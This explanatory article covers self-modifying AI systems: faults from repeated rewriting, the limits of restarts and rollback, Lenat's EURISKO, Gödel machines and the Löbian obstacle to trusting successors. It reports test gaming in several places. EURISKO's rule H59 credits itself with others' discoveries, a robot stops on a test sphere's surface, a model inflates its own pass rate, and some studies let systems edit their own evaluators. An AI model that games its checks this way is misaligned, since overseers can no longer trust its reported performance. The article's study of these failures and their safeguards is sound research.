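# Self-modifying AI systems: faults from repeated rewriting, restarts and control, and the limits of self-prediction

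## What it means for a system to rewrite itself

A self-modifying system is a computer system that changes its own code, instructions, stored memory or weights in a way that affects its later behaviour. Weights are the numbers in a neural network that training adjusts and that determine its output. The changed version then makes the next change. The idea is about as old as electronic computing. The SSEC, which IBM demonstrated in January 1948, could alter its own instructions, although its users rarely had it do so. Language models have widened the range of possible changes because they can read and write code, including the code of the program that runs them.

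Much of the current research is called "recursive self-improvement", a name that assumes the system gets better. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2026) uses "self-evolution" for the process and reserves "self-improvement" for a gain established by comparison. "Self-modification" also doesn't imply improvement. A rewrite is a single self-modification, from proposal to adoption, and it may leave the system better, worse or merely different.

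### What a system can change

The most direct kind of self-modification overwrites machine code, the instructions a processor executes, while the program runs. Whenever Linux starts, its kernel, the core of the operating system, patches its own instructions in memory to suit the processor it finds. This is a mild case because the kernel's developers decided beforehand what it may change, and the changes vanish when the power goes off. On early microcomputers, the start-up program could overwrite itself without harm because the operator keyed in a new copy by hand at every power-on.

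Source code is the text programmers write, which other software translates into machine instructions. It is stored in a file, so a change to it lasts and usually takes effect the next time the program starts.

A system built on a language model can also be modified through its harness, which is the prompts, code, tools and control flow around a model whose weights stay fixed. The harness determines what the model reads before each step, which tools it can call and what happens when a tool fails. Wei and colleagues cite results from SpreadsheetBench, a set of spreadsheet tasks, on which the small model GPT-5.4-nano scored 29.89 percent with its initial set-up. After an automatic method revised the harness and the written instructions for the task, the same model scored 77.58 percent with its weights unchanged.

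Stored memory is a less obvious target of self-modification. An agent, meaning a model that acts through tools over many steps, may save notes about past tasks and load them before new ones. According to *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a stored record counts as self-modification only if later behaviour uses it. An unread log file therefore doesn't count, but a one-line note such as "skip the slow test" can change every later task if the agent loads it each time. Wei and colleagues warn that temporary workarounds can become standing rules in this way, and that users may lose track of them.

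Finally, a system can change its weights. In a method called SEAL, a language model writes training material for itself and then trains on it. The updated model's score on a set of tasks is the reward used to train the model to write better material. Changes to weights are the hardest to review. A person can compare two versions of a prompt or a program line by line, but two sets of weights are long lists of numbers, and finding out why they behave differently can take separate experiments.

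### One rewrite from start to finish

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas*, put the cycle into a short formula. With their settings left out, it reads:

A_next = R(A, F(P(A)))

Here A is the current system, and P builds a candidate from it. F tests the candidate and returns it with the results, and R determines what the system keeps for the next round.

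Suppose a coding agent often fails because its search tool returns thousands of lines and the agent misses the useful one. The agent reads records of these failures left by the incumbent, the version now in use, and proposes changing its harness to show only the twenty best matches. In other designs, a separate model writes the proposal, or the two share the work.

The next step is validation, which a proposed version must pass before it is adopted. Most current systems run the proposed version on a set of tasks and compare its score with the current version's. The Gödel machine, a design Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 2003, would instead require a mathematical proof that the change is useful.

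If the candidate passes, it becomes the successor, the version that runs after the rewrite; otherwise, the incumbent stays. The decision can be automatic or require a person's approval. Some systems, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, also keep an archive of earlier versions and their test results, and build new candidates from any version in it. Archiving a version does not mean adopting it, and an archived version may never do any real work.

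The new code then has to start running, which usually requires a restart, in which the old process stops and a new one begins. Anything the old process held only in its working memory is lost. Persistent state is the data that survives, such as files, databases, saved notes and stored weights, and it can still affect how the new process behaves.

The same goes for rollback, the return to an earlier version. An operator can restore last week's code and still leave in place the notes that this week's code wrote. Wei and colleagues therefore argue that recovery has to cover derived skills, memory and caches (stored copies of earlier results) as well as the code. Even this does not undo effects outside the computer. If a faulty rewrite made a robot arm press too hard and bend a part, rollback changes the arm's next command but does not repair the part.

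After the restart the cycle begins again, with one difference. The records now come from the successor, and so does the next proposal.

### New faults and old ones

A fault is a defect in a system, whether or not it has yet caused wrong behaviour. The wrong behaviour is called a failure.

The program waters a greenhouse. Every hour it reads four soil sensors, averages the readings and opens a valve if the average moisture is below 30 percent. When a sensor stops responding, the program uses that sensor's last reading. It can also rewrite its own code, and it tests each candidate version on a file of recorded days.

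One rewrite is meant to speed up the averaging, but the new code mistakenly skips sensor one. With readings of 20, 40, 40 and 40, the correct average is 35, and the new code returns 40. Both are above 30, so the valve correctly stays shut and the fault causes no failure. Then the bed under sensor one dries out, and the readings are 5, 35, 35 and 35. The correct average is 27.5, which should open the valve, but the new code returns 35 and the plants go without water. The rewrite passes validation if the recorded days include no hour like this.

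A different rewrite of the original program might make it ignore any sensor that has stopped responding, since old readings can mislead. The change is sensible and the new code works as intended. Some weeks later, all four sensors lose power. The averaging code divides by the number of readings, which is now zero, and the program halts with an error. The line that divides has not changed since the program was first written. The program never checked for an empty list, but this did no harm while old readings filled the gaps, because there were always four numbers to average.

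That missing check was a latent fault: one that stays harmless until the environment, the inputs or another part of the system changes. The speed-up introduced a fault, whereas the sensor change exposed one. (The slip in the averaging was latent too, for as long as bed one stayed moist. A fault can be both new and latent.)

The division was arguably not a fault while nothing could make the list empty, and in a program that never changes, the question may matter little. But a system that keeps rewriting itself also keeps changing the conditions under which its old code runs, so the list is guaranteed to be non-empty only until the next rewrite.

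Both rewrites cause a regression, which is a failure in something that worked before the rewrite, but they need different repairs. Comparing the old and new averaging code shows the mistake. After the power cut, the same comparison shows only the sensor change, which contains no mistake. Rolling back that change would get the greenhouse running again, but the faulty division would remain, and a later rewrite could expose it.

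Larger systems have many more places where this can happen. Wei and colleagues note that a change to shared context, scheduling or error recovery in an agent's harness can alter the inputs of components that nobody edited. A regression can then appear far from the edit that caused it, and a test of the edited module alone will miss it.

### Why repetition matters

Ordinary software has faults as well, and programmers add new ones whenever they edit it. Repeated self-modification raises two further difficulties.

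One problem is that small losses can accumulate. Suppose validation accepts a rewrite even if it makes the system up to one percentage point worse at some older task. Wei and colleagues show that after twenty rewrites the system may have lost as much as twenty points on that task, although every rewrite passed validation. The actual loss may be smaller, since later rewrites can recover what earlier ones lost. Comparing each version only with the one before it will not reveal the total loss.

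The other difficulty occurs only in systems that rewrite themselves. Each version results from earlier rewrites and also produces the next one. In the formula above, P, F and R may be parts of A, in which case a rewrite can change how the system proposes, tests or accepts later rewrites.

Suppose the greenhouse program is allowed to edit its own tests. The tests are slow, so it rewrites them to be shorter. They now check only that a candidate finishes each recorded day without an error, not whether it opened the valve at the right hours. The test results look better than before, but the rewrite has introduced a fault that keeps the tests from catching any other fault that produces a wrong answer without halting the program. The averaging slip would pass even if the file contained a hundred days with a dry first bed.

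A weak test can do harm even if no rewrite changes it. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, describe a robotics experiment by Jiaming Wang in which the system accepted a new skill only after replays, paired trials on fresh scenes and a held-out task. Over 123 rounds, the robot never succeeded at the target task. The test for reaching an object counted any position within a sphere around it, and the agent learned to stop exactly on the sphere's surface. Chen and colleagues also describe an experiment by Chenyu Zhou in which a language model judged its own answers. The share of answers it passed rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while the share that were correct, by a measure hidden from the model, stayed at 0.20. *CARE* (2026), a paper on customer-service agents, describes the general problem that feedback can reinforce errors when the part that generates answers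 and the part that evaluates them share a bias.

The obvious precaution is to prevent the system from changing its final test. Wei and colleagues include this in their definition, which allows a candidate to revise its internal checks but not the final assessment. Not every project takes this precaution. Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies whose authors describe their systems as recursively self-improving. In 14 of them, the system changes its own evaluator, scoring guide or tests, and 8 of those 14 report no fixed outside reference to govern the changes.

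### The questions, and how far such systems exist

This raises three questions. Do successive rewrites introduce faults, or do they expose faults that were already there? How much control does an operator gain by stopping a system, restarting it or restoring an earlier version, given what survives in persistent state? And does a system's own complexity limit how well it can forecast its later output or behaviour? Such a forecast is called self-prediction, and it matters to every rewrite because a system that proposes a change implicitly predicts how its successor will behave.

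As of late 2026, agents that edit their own harness are common in research. The organisers of a workshop at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, wrote in 2026 that language-model agents "now rewrite their own codebases or prompts". Of the 90 studies that Chen and colleagues examined, 64 had appeared since 1 September 2026, and in 52 the change was to part of the system that ran the loop. Fewer systems alter the way they produce further changes. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a September 2026 survey by Wu, Xu and colleagues that is not yet peer-reviewed, concludes that systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next ones. It finds no proof so far of unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement.

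Companies use the same models on their own software. *RSI Is the New AGI* cites a blog post by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, stating that Claude writes 80 percent of the company's code. The share was less than 5 percent before the preview release of its coding tool, Claude Code. These self-reported figures measure only who writes the code. People still set the goals and approve most of the changes, and Anthropic says that reviewing the code has become a bottleneck.

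## EURISKO: a program that edited its own rules

By the early 1980s Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, had a program called EURISKO that edited its own rules. It ran on office workstations and had no neural network. Some of its edits improved the program, many broke it, and one exploited the way the program scored itself.

EURISKO grew out of AM (Automated Mathematician), the subject of Lenat's 1976 doctoral thesis. AM started with 115 concepts from set theory and a fixed list of heuristics, which are rules of thumb such as "if a concept has few examples, try a more general version of it". It arrived at arithmetic and prime numbers by altering and combining concepts. In *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, a journalist's account that draws on interviews with Lenat, Johnson (1984) reports that the share of good concepts fell from 62.5 percent early on to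 under 10 percent later, when AM was defining such things as numbers that are both odd and even. Lenat concluded that heuristics about sets worked poorly for arithmetic, and that the program would have to find new heuristics as well as new concepts.

### Rules stored as data

EURISKO stored all its knowledge in units, which are records with named slots, as Lenat explained in *EURISKO* (1983), the main paper on the program. Each heuristic was also a unit, and its slots held small pieces of Lisp, the programming language Lenat used. One slot held a quick test of whether the heuristic might apply, another held a stricter test, and others held the actions to take. Further slots recorded how long the heuristic took to run and who or what had created it.

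Lenat deliberately did not separate rules from rules about rules. Heuristics had the same form as other concepts, so a heuristic that modified concepts could also modify heuristics. For example, one rule was to consider generalising any operator that had often worked well. It applied to other heuristics as well as to arithmetic operations, since a heuristic is a kind of operator.

Each unit also had a score called Worth, between 0 and 1000. One weapon in a war game, for instance, started with a Worth of 500, which fell to 100 after many simulated battles because ships with enough armour were immune to it. A second score, MyWorth, measured how useful the unit had been to EURISKO itself. The same weapon's MyWorth fell from 500 to 400 after EURISKO spent time comparing it with other weapons, with little benefit.

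To decide what to do next, EURISKO picked a topic, then the highest-rated task on that topic's list, then the heuristics that might help with the task. Other things being equal, it ran specific heuristics before general ones, fast ones before slow ones, and those with high Worth before those with low Worth. Afterwards it recorded what each heuristic had produced.

EURISKO rarely produced valuable new heuristics. In about 500 hours of work on mathematics, it considered a thousand new concepts and rated 200 of them interesting. Eleven of the new concepts were heuristics that Lenat judged valuable, and seven were useful new kinds of slot. None of the eleven was a powerful heuristic specific to set theory or number theory.

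### The rule that credited itself

One of the first heuristics EURISKO made, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat and his colleagues looked at it and could not see what was so good about it. After watching it run, they found that whenever the program made a conjecture of high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

H59 edited the record of which rule had made each discovery. It didn't change the conjectures or the code that computed the scores, so that code worked as designed but used a false record. Lenat does not print the scoring code, but his description implies that a rule gained worth from valuable discoveries credited to it, and that any rule could enter a name as the discoverer.

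In Johnson's slightly different version, the heuristic searched for the new concepts with the highest Worth and put its name in their "My Creator" slots. He adds that it had, in effect, "learned how to cheat", which suggests more than either account supports. Neither explains how H59 arose, and it needn't have contained any aim of raising its own score. If some edit happened to produce a rule that wrote its name in the right place, the scoring system would have rated that rule highly.

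EURISKO was good at finding loopholes. Lenat used it to design fleets for Traveller, a war game in which players build spaceships on a fixed budget, and won the American championships with them in 1981 and 1982. One rule said that a hit on a ship's crew cut the crew to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO therefore designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so that the first hit left 100, which was still enough. Lenat was happy with this because he wanted to win the tournament. H59 was a similar find, but it got around EURISKO's own rules.

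### Rules that removed rules, and edits that broke code

Lenat describes a second fault as even stranger. EURISKO produced a heuristic to delete all machine-made heuristics because they were terrible. The scores offered no protection, because a new rule could evidently delete others before it had built up a record of its own. The deletions stopped because the heuristic was itself machine-made and EURISKO happened to delete it among the first, which Lenat attributes to luck. If it had come last in the order of deletion, EURISKO would have lost every heuristic it had ever made.

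In another case the scoring worked as Lenat had hoped. A heuristic called H12 had a good record, so another rule led EURISKO to try generalising it. H12's quick test had several conditions joined by AND, and EURISKO replaced AND with OR. The new version passed the quick test much more often, but it passed the stricter test no more often than before. EURISKO's records showed this, and it deleted the new version. It then wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake, such as one against replacing AND with OR in the conditions of a heuristic. Most of these were probably too sweeping, so the program followed each only some of the time and kept count of the results. It permanently kept the one about AND and OR, along with a variant of another.

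EURISKO had less success editing ordinary program code. In Lisp, EQ checks whether two things are the same object in memory, and EQUAL checks whether they have the same contents. EURISKO correctly conjectured that EQ was a special case of EQUAL. It then tried putting an EQ test in front of EQUAL, and to Lenat's surprise EQUAL got faster. A small bug in Interlisp-D, the version of Lisp he was using, had made EQUAL needlessly slow on identical objects.

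EURISKO also replaced EQUAL with EQ in its own code. Given two separately built copies of the same list, EQUAL returns true and EQ returns false, so the swap saves time on every run but gives a wrong answer whenever the program needs to recognise such copies as equal. Lenat reports that most of these swaps were "downright bugs", though a few edits of this kind were improvements. They came from a heuristic that favoured any faster function that could "often" replace a slower one.

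Other edits loosened a test by dropping one of its conditions. For example, a test might check that x is a list, and then that the first item of x is a number. Without the first condition, the second also runs on things that have no first item, and the program stops with an error. After errors of this kind, EURISKO formed a heuristic that conditions are safe to drop only when their order doesn't matter.

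EURISKO made its most destructive edits after it had singled out atoms, the indivisible symbols of Lisp, as a separate category. It began overwriting data attached to them, which wrecked the environment it was running in. Lenat says this was hard to prevent and reports no fix. He had also stored the program's main control loop as editable units so that EURISKO could improve it, but he writes that its attempts "always resulted in bugs".

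Johnson is the only source for two other stories. In the first, "mutant" heuristics did little except trigger themselves again, which left the program in an endless loop. This is plausible, because the 1983 paper describes how EURISKO detected such loops from records of normal running times, but the paper reports no heuristic that behaved this way. In the second, the organisers of the Traveller tournament threatened to end it if Lenat won a third time. Lenat told Johnson this in an interview. In the paper, which he submitted in August 1982, he was still looking forward to competing in 1983.

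### A part the program could not change

H59 was hard to guard against because EURISKO's rules could edit all of its code, including any check Lenat might have added against false credit. He finally set aside a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the system could not modify. Wei and colleagues' definition likewise requires that a candidate not revise the final assessment, and experimenters have needed the same protection again with later systems that gamed their tests.

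Lenat does not say what the protected part contained or how well it worked. Protecting the scoring code would not have been enough, since H59 never touched it. The protected part would also have had to control the list of discoverers. For example, it could have recorded which rule was running when a conjecture appeared and ignored any name that a rule added later.

Protecting part of the program limited what EURISKO could improve. Lenat had wanted it to be able to revise everything in itself, but it could no longer revise whatever he moved into the protected part, and only a person could correct a mistake there. This probably mattered little for EURISKO, because its edits to its own control code had never worked, but it would matter more for a program that was good at such edits.

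### Why small edits to Lisp often made sense

Most random changes to a computer program break it, but AM got far by changing bits of Lisp. Lenat came to think this worked mainly because of the language. AM stored each concept as a short Lisp test. The test for a set of sets took about two lines and amounted to "s is a set, and every member of s is a set". If AM replaced "set" with "list", it got a test for lists of lists, which is also a sensible concept. Lisp is closely related to mathematics, so many mathematical ideas are short expressions in it, and a small change to one often produces another mathematical idea.

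The advantage shrank as AM went on. Its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and the same kinds of edit produced fewer useful results. When Lenat first let heuristics edit heuristics, the results were even worse, terrible "time after time". Each heuristic had one large block of code for its conditions and another for its actions, some over a page long.

Over about six years he broke these blocks up. Many rules printed something just before they finished, for instance, so he gave heuristics a slot for final printing and moved that code into it. He did the same for one type of test or action after another, until the average piece of code in a slot had shrunk from 60 lines to 3. The old editing operations then produced a high percentage of good heuristics again. Each slot now held code of a known form with a known purpose, so a change usually replaced one meaningful instruction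 with another. In a long block, a change could easily remove something that a later line depended on.

In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and Brown generalise this into an argument about representation, the form in which a program stores what it knows. They ask where the meaning of a machine's discoveries resides, which matters for deciding who deserves credit for them. If edits to AM's definitions made sense because Lisp suits mathematics, part of the credit belongs to Lisp's designers and to Lenat for using it.

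The explanation is plausible, but Lenat never tested it properly. He admits that it is circular, because he took his criteria for success from EURISKO's runs and then used them to explain those same runs. A fair test would apply the same edits to long and short versions of the same heuristics and count the useful results from each.

Even where the explanation holds, a meaningful edit can be a bad one. Replacing AND with OR in a short slot of H12 produced a valid rule that ran without error but was useless. Short, well-labelled pieces of code make a rewrite more likely to run, but they may also make its faults harder to notice, because nothing crashes.

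### Lenat's own part, and the recovered code

Lenat acknowledged that EURISKO relied on his help. For the tournament he typed in 146 concepts by hand. The program then ran for 1,300 hours of processor time, and about every 12 hours he went through the results, removed heuristics he thought invalid and rewarded those he liked. He credited the victory about 60 percent to himself and 40 percent to EURISKO, and said neither could have won without the other. In mathematics he tidied up the program's findings, in one case replacing a slow method of factoring numbers with a fast one.

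Lenat's intervention affects the evidence on faults as well as discoveries. He removed bad rules every morning, so his runs can't show how far faults would have built up if he had left the program alone. He does say that some of the errors he caught would have wasted "inordinate amounts of time" before EURISKO corrected them.

The published criticism concentrated on AM. Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in *AM*, used the program as an example of research built on impressive programs whose theoretical content is unclear, and called its techniques "somewhat obscure". Their article appeared directly before Lenat and Brown's in the same issue of *Artificial Intelligence*. Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, granted that AM had shown novel behaviour but called it a methodological failure, because nobody had run follow-up studies to find out why it succeeded and failed. Haase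 (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, was more favourable about Lenat's later effort to explain AM's problems. He considered it something of a novelty, since AI researchers usually dropped a project after a handful of examples.

For decades outsiders could not check any of this, because Lenat kept EURISKO's source code to himself and later said he had no copy. White_Flame describes in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* how hobbyists found the code in November 2023. They searched for file names printed in Lenat's thesis and found his old files in SAILDART, a public archive of Stanford material. The files had been password-protected until his death that year.

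Another programmer, seveno4, then got EURISKO running in Medley, a modern revival of Interlisp, "with almost no changes". seveno4's instructions, published in *EURISKO*, let anyone start the program but include no results from running it. Someone could now look for the scoring code and see how H59 got its score of 999. Repeating the original runs would be harder, because Lenat decided in the mornings which rules to keep as part of those runs.

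## The Gödel machine: rewriting only after a proof

EURISKO adopted new rules before it had evidence of how well they worked, so a bad rule could do damage before it was detected. In *Gödel Machines* (2003), Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist at the Swiss research institute IDSIA, described a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after it has proved mathematically that the rewrite is useful. He named it after Kurt Gödel, the logician who in 1931 constructed formal statements about their own provability.

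### What the machine starts with

The machine has a single life, divided into time steps, and it receives rewards as numbers among its inputs. Its goal is to make its expected total reward, from now until the end of its life, as large as possible. This total is its utility:

u(s, Env) = E[ r(now) + ... + r(T) | s, Env ]

Here s is the content of the machine's memory, Env is the state of its environment, r(t) is the reward at step t, and T is the last step. E is the expected value, given s and Env. Schmidhuber allows other goals, such as doing as well as possible in the worst case, provided someone can state them formally.

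The first version of the software has two parts that run side by side. One is an ordinary problem solver, such as a standard learning algorithm, that deals with the environment. The other is a proof searcher, which works from axioms, statements assumed true without proof. Some axioms state how each hardware instruction changes the memory. Others give the resources each operation uses, the events that bring reward, the rules of arithmetic and probability, and whatever the designers know about the environment. Another group lists the original content of the memory, including the program itself.

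A program can contain a complete description of itself without circularity. Programs that print their own text have long existed, and the Gödel machine can read its own code in memory like any other data.

### The search and the switch

The searcher runs small programs, called proof techniques, that write proofs. A technique can extend a proof only through a few fixed instructions. One adds an axiom, and another applies a rule of inference to two earlier lines. Since no instruction adds an arbitrary line, every finished proof is valid. Another instruction reads part of the memory and adds the content to the proof as an observed fact with a time attached. It does nothing when applied to parts that reading would change, such as the counter that tracks which instruction is running.

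A technique also writes a candidate rewrite, which is a program that would alter the software if it ran. The search ends when some technique proves the target theorem for its candidate. In simplified form, the theorem reads:

u(run the candidate at time t1) > u(keep the present software at time t1)

Time t1 lies slightly in the future because checking takes time. Once the searcher has the theorem, a short routine confirms that t1 has not passed, changes one bit in memory from 0 to 1, waits until t1 has passed and hands control to the candidate.

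The candidate may then overwrite all of the software, including the axioms, the goal and the proof searcher. It can replace the goal only if the change is an improvement by the old goal's standard. In Schmidhuber's example, the machine might delete its proof searcher if it would earn the most reward by repeating one simple action as fast as possible, because searching for proofs would waste time.

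### What the optimality theorem promises

Schmidhuber's main theorem has two stated assumptions: the utility function can be written formally, and the axioms are consistent, meaning no contradiction follows from them. Under these assumptions, whenever the machine switches, switching has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find something else.

The right-hand side of the target theorem is the utility of keeping the present software. Because that software continues to search, its utility already includes any better candidate it would find later. Suppose that a candidate found today would bring an expected reward of 100, while another hour of search would find one that brings 120 even after the delay. The target theorem is then false for today's candidate, so the machine keeps searching, whereas a rule that accepted every improvement would switch today.

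Schmidhuber calls such a switch "globally optimal", but only relative to the axioms, the time available and the initial proof searcher. The machine makes no improvement whose value it cannot prove, and Gödel's work implies that some true statements about its own future will have no proof. Rice's theorem sets a related limit on deciding what programs do. If the searcher never proves a target theorem, the machine runs its original software for its whole lifetime. The optimality theorem still holds in that case because it covers only the switches that occur.

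Consistency is also too weak an assumption, because axioms can be free of contradiction and still be false. The argument needs soundness, which means that everything the system proves is true. Suppose the greenhouse program from the first section were a Gödel machine, and its axioms included the statement that at least one of the four sensors always responds. It could then prove that ignoring dead sensors improves the watering, but after the power cut it would still divide by zero and halt. The proof would contain no mistake, but the program would still have the latent fault because one axiom was false.

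A proof also cannot correct a badly chosen goal. EURISKO's rule H59 raised its score by adding its name to other rules' discoveries. If the formal goal had been a high score, a proof searcher could have shown that H59 was useful.

### Why no full implementation exists

Nobody has built a complete Gödel machine, and one reason is how long the proof search can take. Schmidhuber's initial searcher gives each proof technique a share of running time equal to its probability. He proves that the search takes at most 1/P times as long as the best technique would take alone, where P is the constant probability assigned to that technique. Longer techniques have lower probabilities, so this factor is larger for them.

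The constant can be enormous. In a language with 10 instructions, a technique 20 instructions long has a probability of 1 in 10^20. If the technique runs for a thousand steps, the search may need about 10^23 steps. A computer that performs a billion steps a second would take about three million years to complete them.

The machine can in principle rewrite the searcher to make it faster, but the original searcher must first find that rewrite. Schmidhuber's paper ends with the practical question of which useful theorems the designers should add as axioms so that the machine doesn't have to prove them.

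Writing the axioms is a second difficulty. A designer can describe a processor formally because engineers specify it in detail, but no such specification exists for a greenhouse, a market or a conversation with a user. Schmidhuber replies that the axioms may describe probabilities instead of certainties, and that people can write down whatever they know about an environment. Even so, a proof of higher expected reward needs axioms detailed enough to compare two possible futures of the whole machine.

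Schmidhuber answers the objection that automated proof is very hard by saying that people face the same limits, and that if a rewrite has no proof of usefulness, "then humans cannot do much either". This underrates what people do without proofs. Programmers routinely keep changes that pass tests, and the Darwin Gödel Machine later adopted that approach.

### Approving a successor without knowing its actions

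Faster computers or better provers might shorten the search for proofs. Even with unlimited computing power, another difficulty would remain when the successor also acts on proofs that it has yet to find.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) analysed it in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). An agent "tiles" if it approves building agents very like itself, with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. A self-improving system must at least tile to pass its goals safely down a line of successors.

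A parent can easily approve a successor whose behaviour is simple, such as one that follows a fixed watering timetable, because it can check every hour of the timetable. But a parent usually builds a more capable successor because it can't work out all the right actions itself. Someone who could predict every move a strong chess program will make could play just as well. The parent must therefore approve the successor from general facts about how it chooses. This is called Vinge's principle, after Vernor Vinge. Fallenstein and Soares's *Vingean Reflection* describes the aim as reliable reasoning about future versions that may be far more intelligent than the reasoner.

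The successor acts only on proofs, but the parent can rely on this only if it can establish that whatever the successor proves is true.

### Löb's theorem

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, set out the argument for a simple kind of agent. It has a fallback action that its designers consider acceptable, which in the greenhouse could be ten minutes of water every morning. A clever but untrusted component suggests other actions, each with a proof that it is at least as good as the fallback. A verifier checks the proof. If it is valid, the agent takes the suggested action, and otherwise it takes the fallback.

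The proofs use a formal system T. It could be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, from which almost all ordinary mathematics follows. Now suppose the agent considers a successor of the same design, also using T, with a faster suggester. It would like to reason as follows:

1. The successor will take either the fallback or an action that T proves to be at least as good.
2. If it takes the fallback, the result is as good as the fallback.
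3. If it takes another action, T proves that the action is at least as good, so it is.

The first step follows from the successor's code, and the second is trivial. The third requires the agent to prove, inside T, statements of the form "if T proves S, then S". Martin Löb showed in 1955 when this is possible:

If T proves "if T proves S, then S", then T proves S.

If a formal system T includes enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs, then for any statement S, T can prove "if T proves S, then S is true" only when T can already prove S.

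The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves "if T proves S, then S", and let U be T with the added assumption that S is false. U proves that T does not prove S, since otherwise S would be true. U also proves that if T does not prove S, then adding "S is false" to T creates no contradiction, which means that U is consistent. U therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. Since adding "S is false" to T leads to a contradiction, T proves S.

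In the greenhouse, S is the statement that a given action is at least as good as the fallback. The agent doesn't know which action the successor will choose, so it needs the third step for every possible action. By Löb's theorem, T would then have to prove that every possible action is at least as good as ten minutes of water, including never opening the valve again. That is false, so a sound T doesn't prove it. The third step therefore fails, and the agent has to reject a successor that differs from it only in speed.

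This is the Löbian obstacle. It arises only for proofs that a successor will find later, because the agent must accept them unseen. If the suggester supplies a proof now, the verifier can check it line by line and conclude S directly.

### Consequences for Gödel machines

Fallenstein and Soares argue that Gödel machines face the obstacle in two places. A machine that considers a successor with the same axioms cannot prove those axioms consistent, so it cannot show that the successor's later rewrites will be good. Schmidhuber correctly says that proving the target theorem also proves a rewrite good for all the later rewrites it affects. But this makes the theorem harder to prove, because the machine must first establish something about all of them.

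The second problem is that the machine must compare each rewrite with staying as it is. Anything can be proved from inconsistent axioms, so a machine that has them might "prove" that any rewrite is useful, including, by luck, the best one possible. The machine cannot rule out that its axioms are inconsistent, so Fallenstein and Soares conclude that it can't prove any action strictly better than carrying on as it is.

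None of this contradicts Schmidhuber's optimality theorem, which describes what follows from a proof of the target theorem. The optimality theorem doesn't guarantee that such a proof exists, so the machine may be safe but never rewrite itself.

The obstacle doesn't rule out every rewrite either. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the machine starts with a problem solver that needs a very long preparation phase, in a world where repeatedly pressing a lever brings the highest possible reward. A short proof shows that it should stop preparing and press the lever. Because the new version follows a fixed routine, the machine doesn't have to accept any proofs in advance. It is less clear whether the machine could make the rewrite in his other example, which doubles the speed of a subroutine in its proof searcher. It would need a proof that the faster version does at least as well, whatever that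 version later proves and adopts.

### Successors with weaker axioms

Löb's theorem applies only when parent and successor use the same system. A stronger system can prove that a weaker one is sound, which suggests giving each successor slightly weaker axioms than its parent.

Let T0 be ZFC. Let T1 be T0 plus, for every statement S, the axiom "if T0 proves S, then S". Let T2 be T1 plus the corresponding axioms about T1. Now consider three versions of the greenhouse agent.

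The founder uses T2 and proposes a successor that uses T1. The third step of the argument needs "if T1 proves S, then S", which is an axiom of T2, so the founder approves. The second version uses T1 and proposes a successor that uses T0. T1 has the necessary axioms about T0, so the second version approves too.

The third version uses T0, which has no added axioms about its own proofs or those of an equally strong successor. Because of Löb's theorem, it can't approve another agent that uses T0, so the chain ends after two rewrites. The third version can still water the plants, and it can adopt a fixed routine if it can prove directly what the routine will do. But it can't hand over to another version that will make its own proofs.

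Fallenstein and Soares start with T7, which allows seven rewrites. A larger number only delays the point where rewriting must stop, and the designers have to choose it before they know how many rewrites the system will need. Each successor can also prove less than its parent, even though rewriting is meant to improve the system.

Fallenstein found a better sequence in 2013. In this endless sequence, every system is sound and can prove the next one sound, but only for statements that something holds at every time step, where a computer can check each step. "On no day do the beds dry out" has this form if a program can compute what happens on each day. Fallenstein and Soares show how to fit an agent's goal to this form by giving later rewards less weight, so that the total over an unlimited future stays finite. Such an agent could justify any number of rewrites. They call this a partial solution,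 and it assumes that the utilities are computable.

### The procrastination paradox

If the agent is given an axiom that its successors' proofs are true even when they use the same proof system, that system is inconsistent by Löb's theorem. Fallenstein and Soares describe how an agent with such an axiom would behave.

The agent's goal is for a button to be pressed, no matter when. At each time step it can press the button or do nothing, and if it does nothing, it faces the same choice at the next step with the same code. The agent reasons that if it does nothing now, its next version will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed anyway. It takes that version's proofs to be true, so it concludes that the button will get pressed in both cases and that it may wait. Every later version reasons the same way, so the button is never pressed.

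A deadline would remove the paradox. If the button had to be pressed by the tenth step, the version at that step could not rely on a later one, so it would press the button. Without a deadline, each version can rely on the next, so no version has to press it.

An agent that uses plain ZFC presses the button at once, because it can't prove that its successor will do so. The Löbian obstacle therefore blocks a bad decision to delay as well as good rewrites, and any repair has to allow the good rewrites without also allowing the delay. Changing from proofs to probabilities is not enough on its own. In 2013, Paul Christiano and colleagues designed a system that reasons about its own probabilities, and Fallenstein later found almost the same paradox in it.

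### Trust in later beliefs

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents another probabilistic approach, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes for longer. Each probability is like the market price of a bet that pays one dollar if the statement is true. The algorithm has to set prices so that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Any program that meets this requirement is called a logical inductor.

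Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's current probabilities agree with its predictions of its later ones. If it predicts that it will give a statement a probability of 0.8 next week, it soon starts giving that statement about 0.8.

Agreement on average is not enough for trust. Suppose it gives a statement 0.5 today, and expects to give it 0 next week if it is true and 1 if it is false. The average forecast for next week is 0.5, the same as today's figure, but next week's belief would be wrong every time. The authors therefore prove a stronger property, which they call self-trust. Roughly, for any statement S and any level p:

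P_now(S is true and P_later(S) > p) ≥ p × P_now(P_later(S) > p)

The inductor's current probability for S, conditional on it later giving S a probability above 0.9, should be at least about 0.9. The inequality holds up to an error that shrinks as the inductor runs longer.

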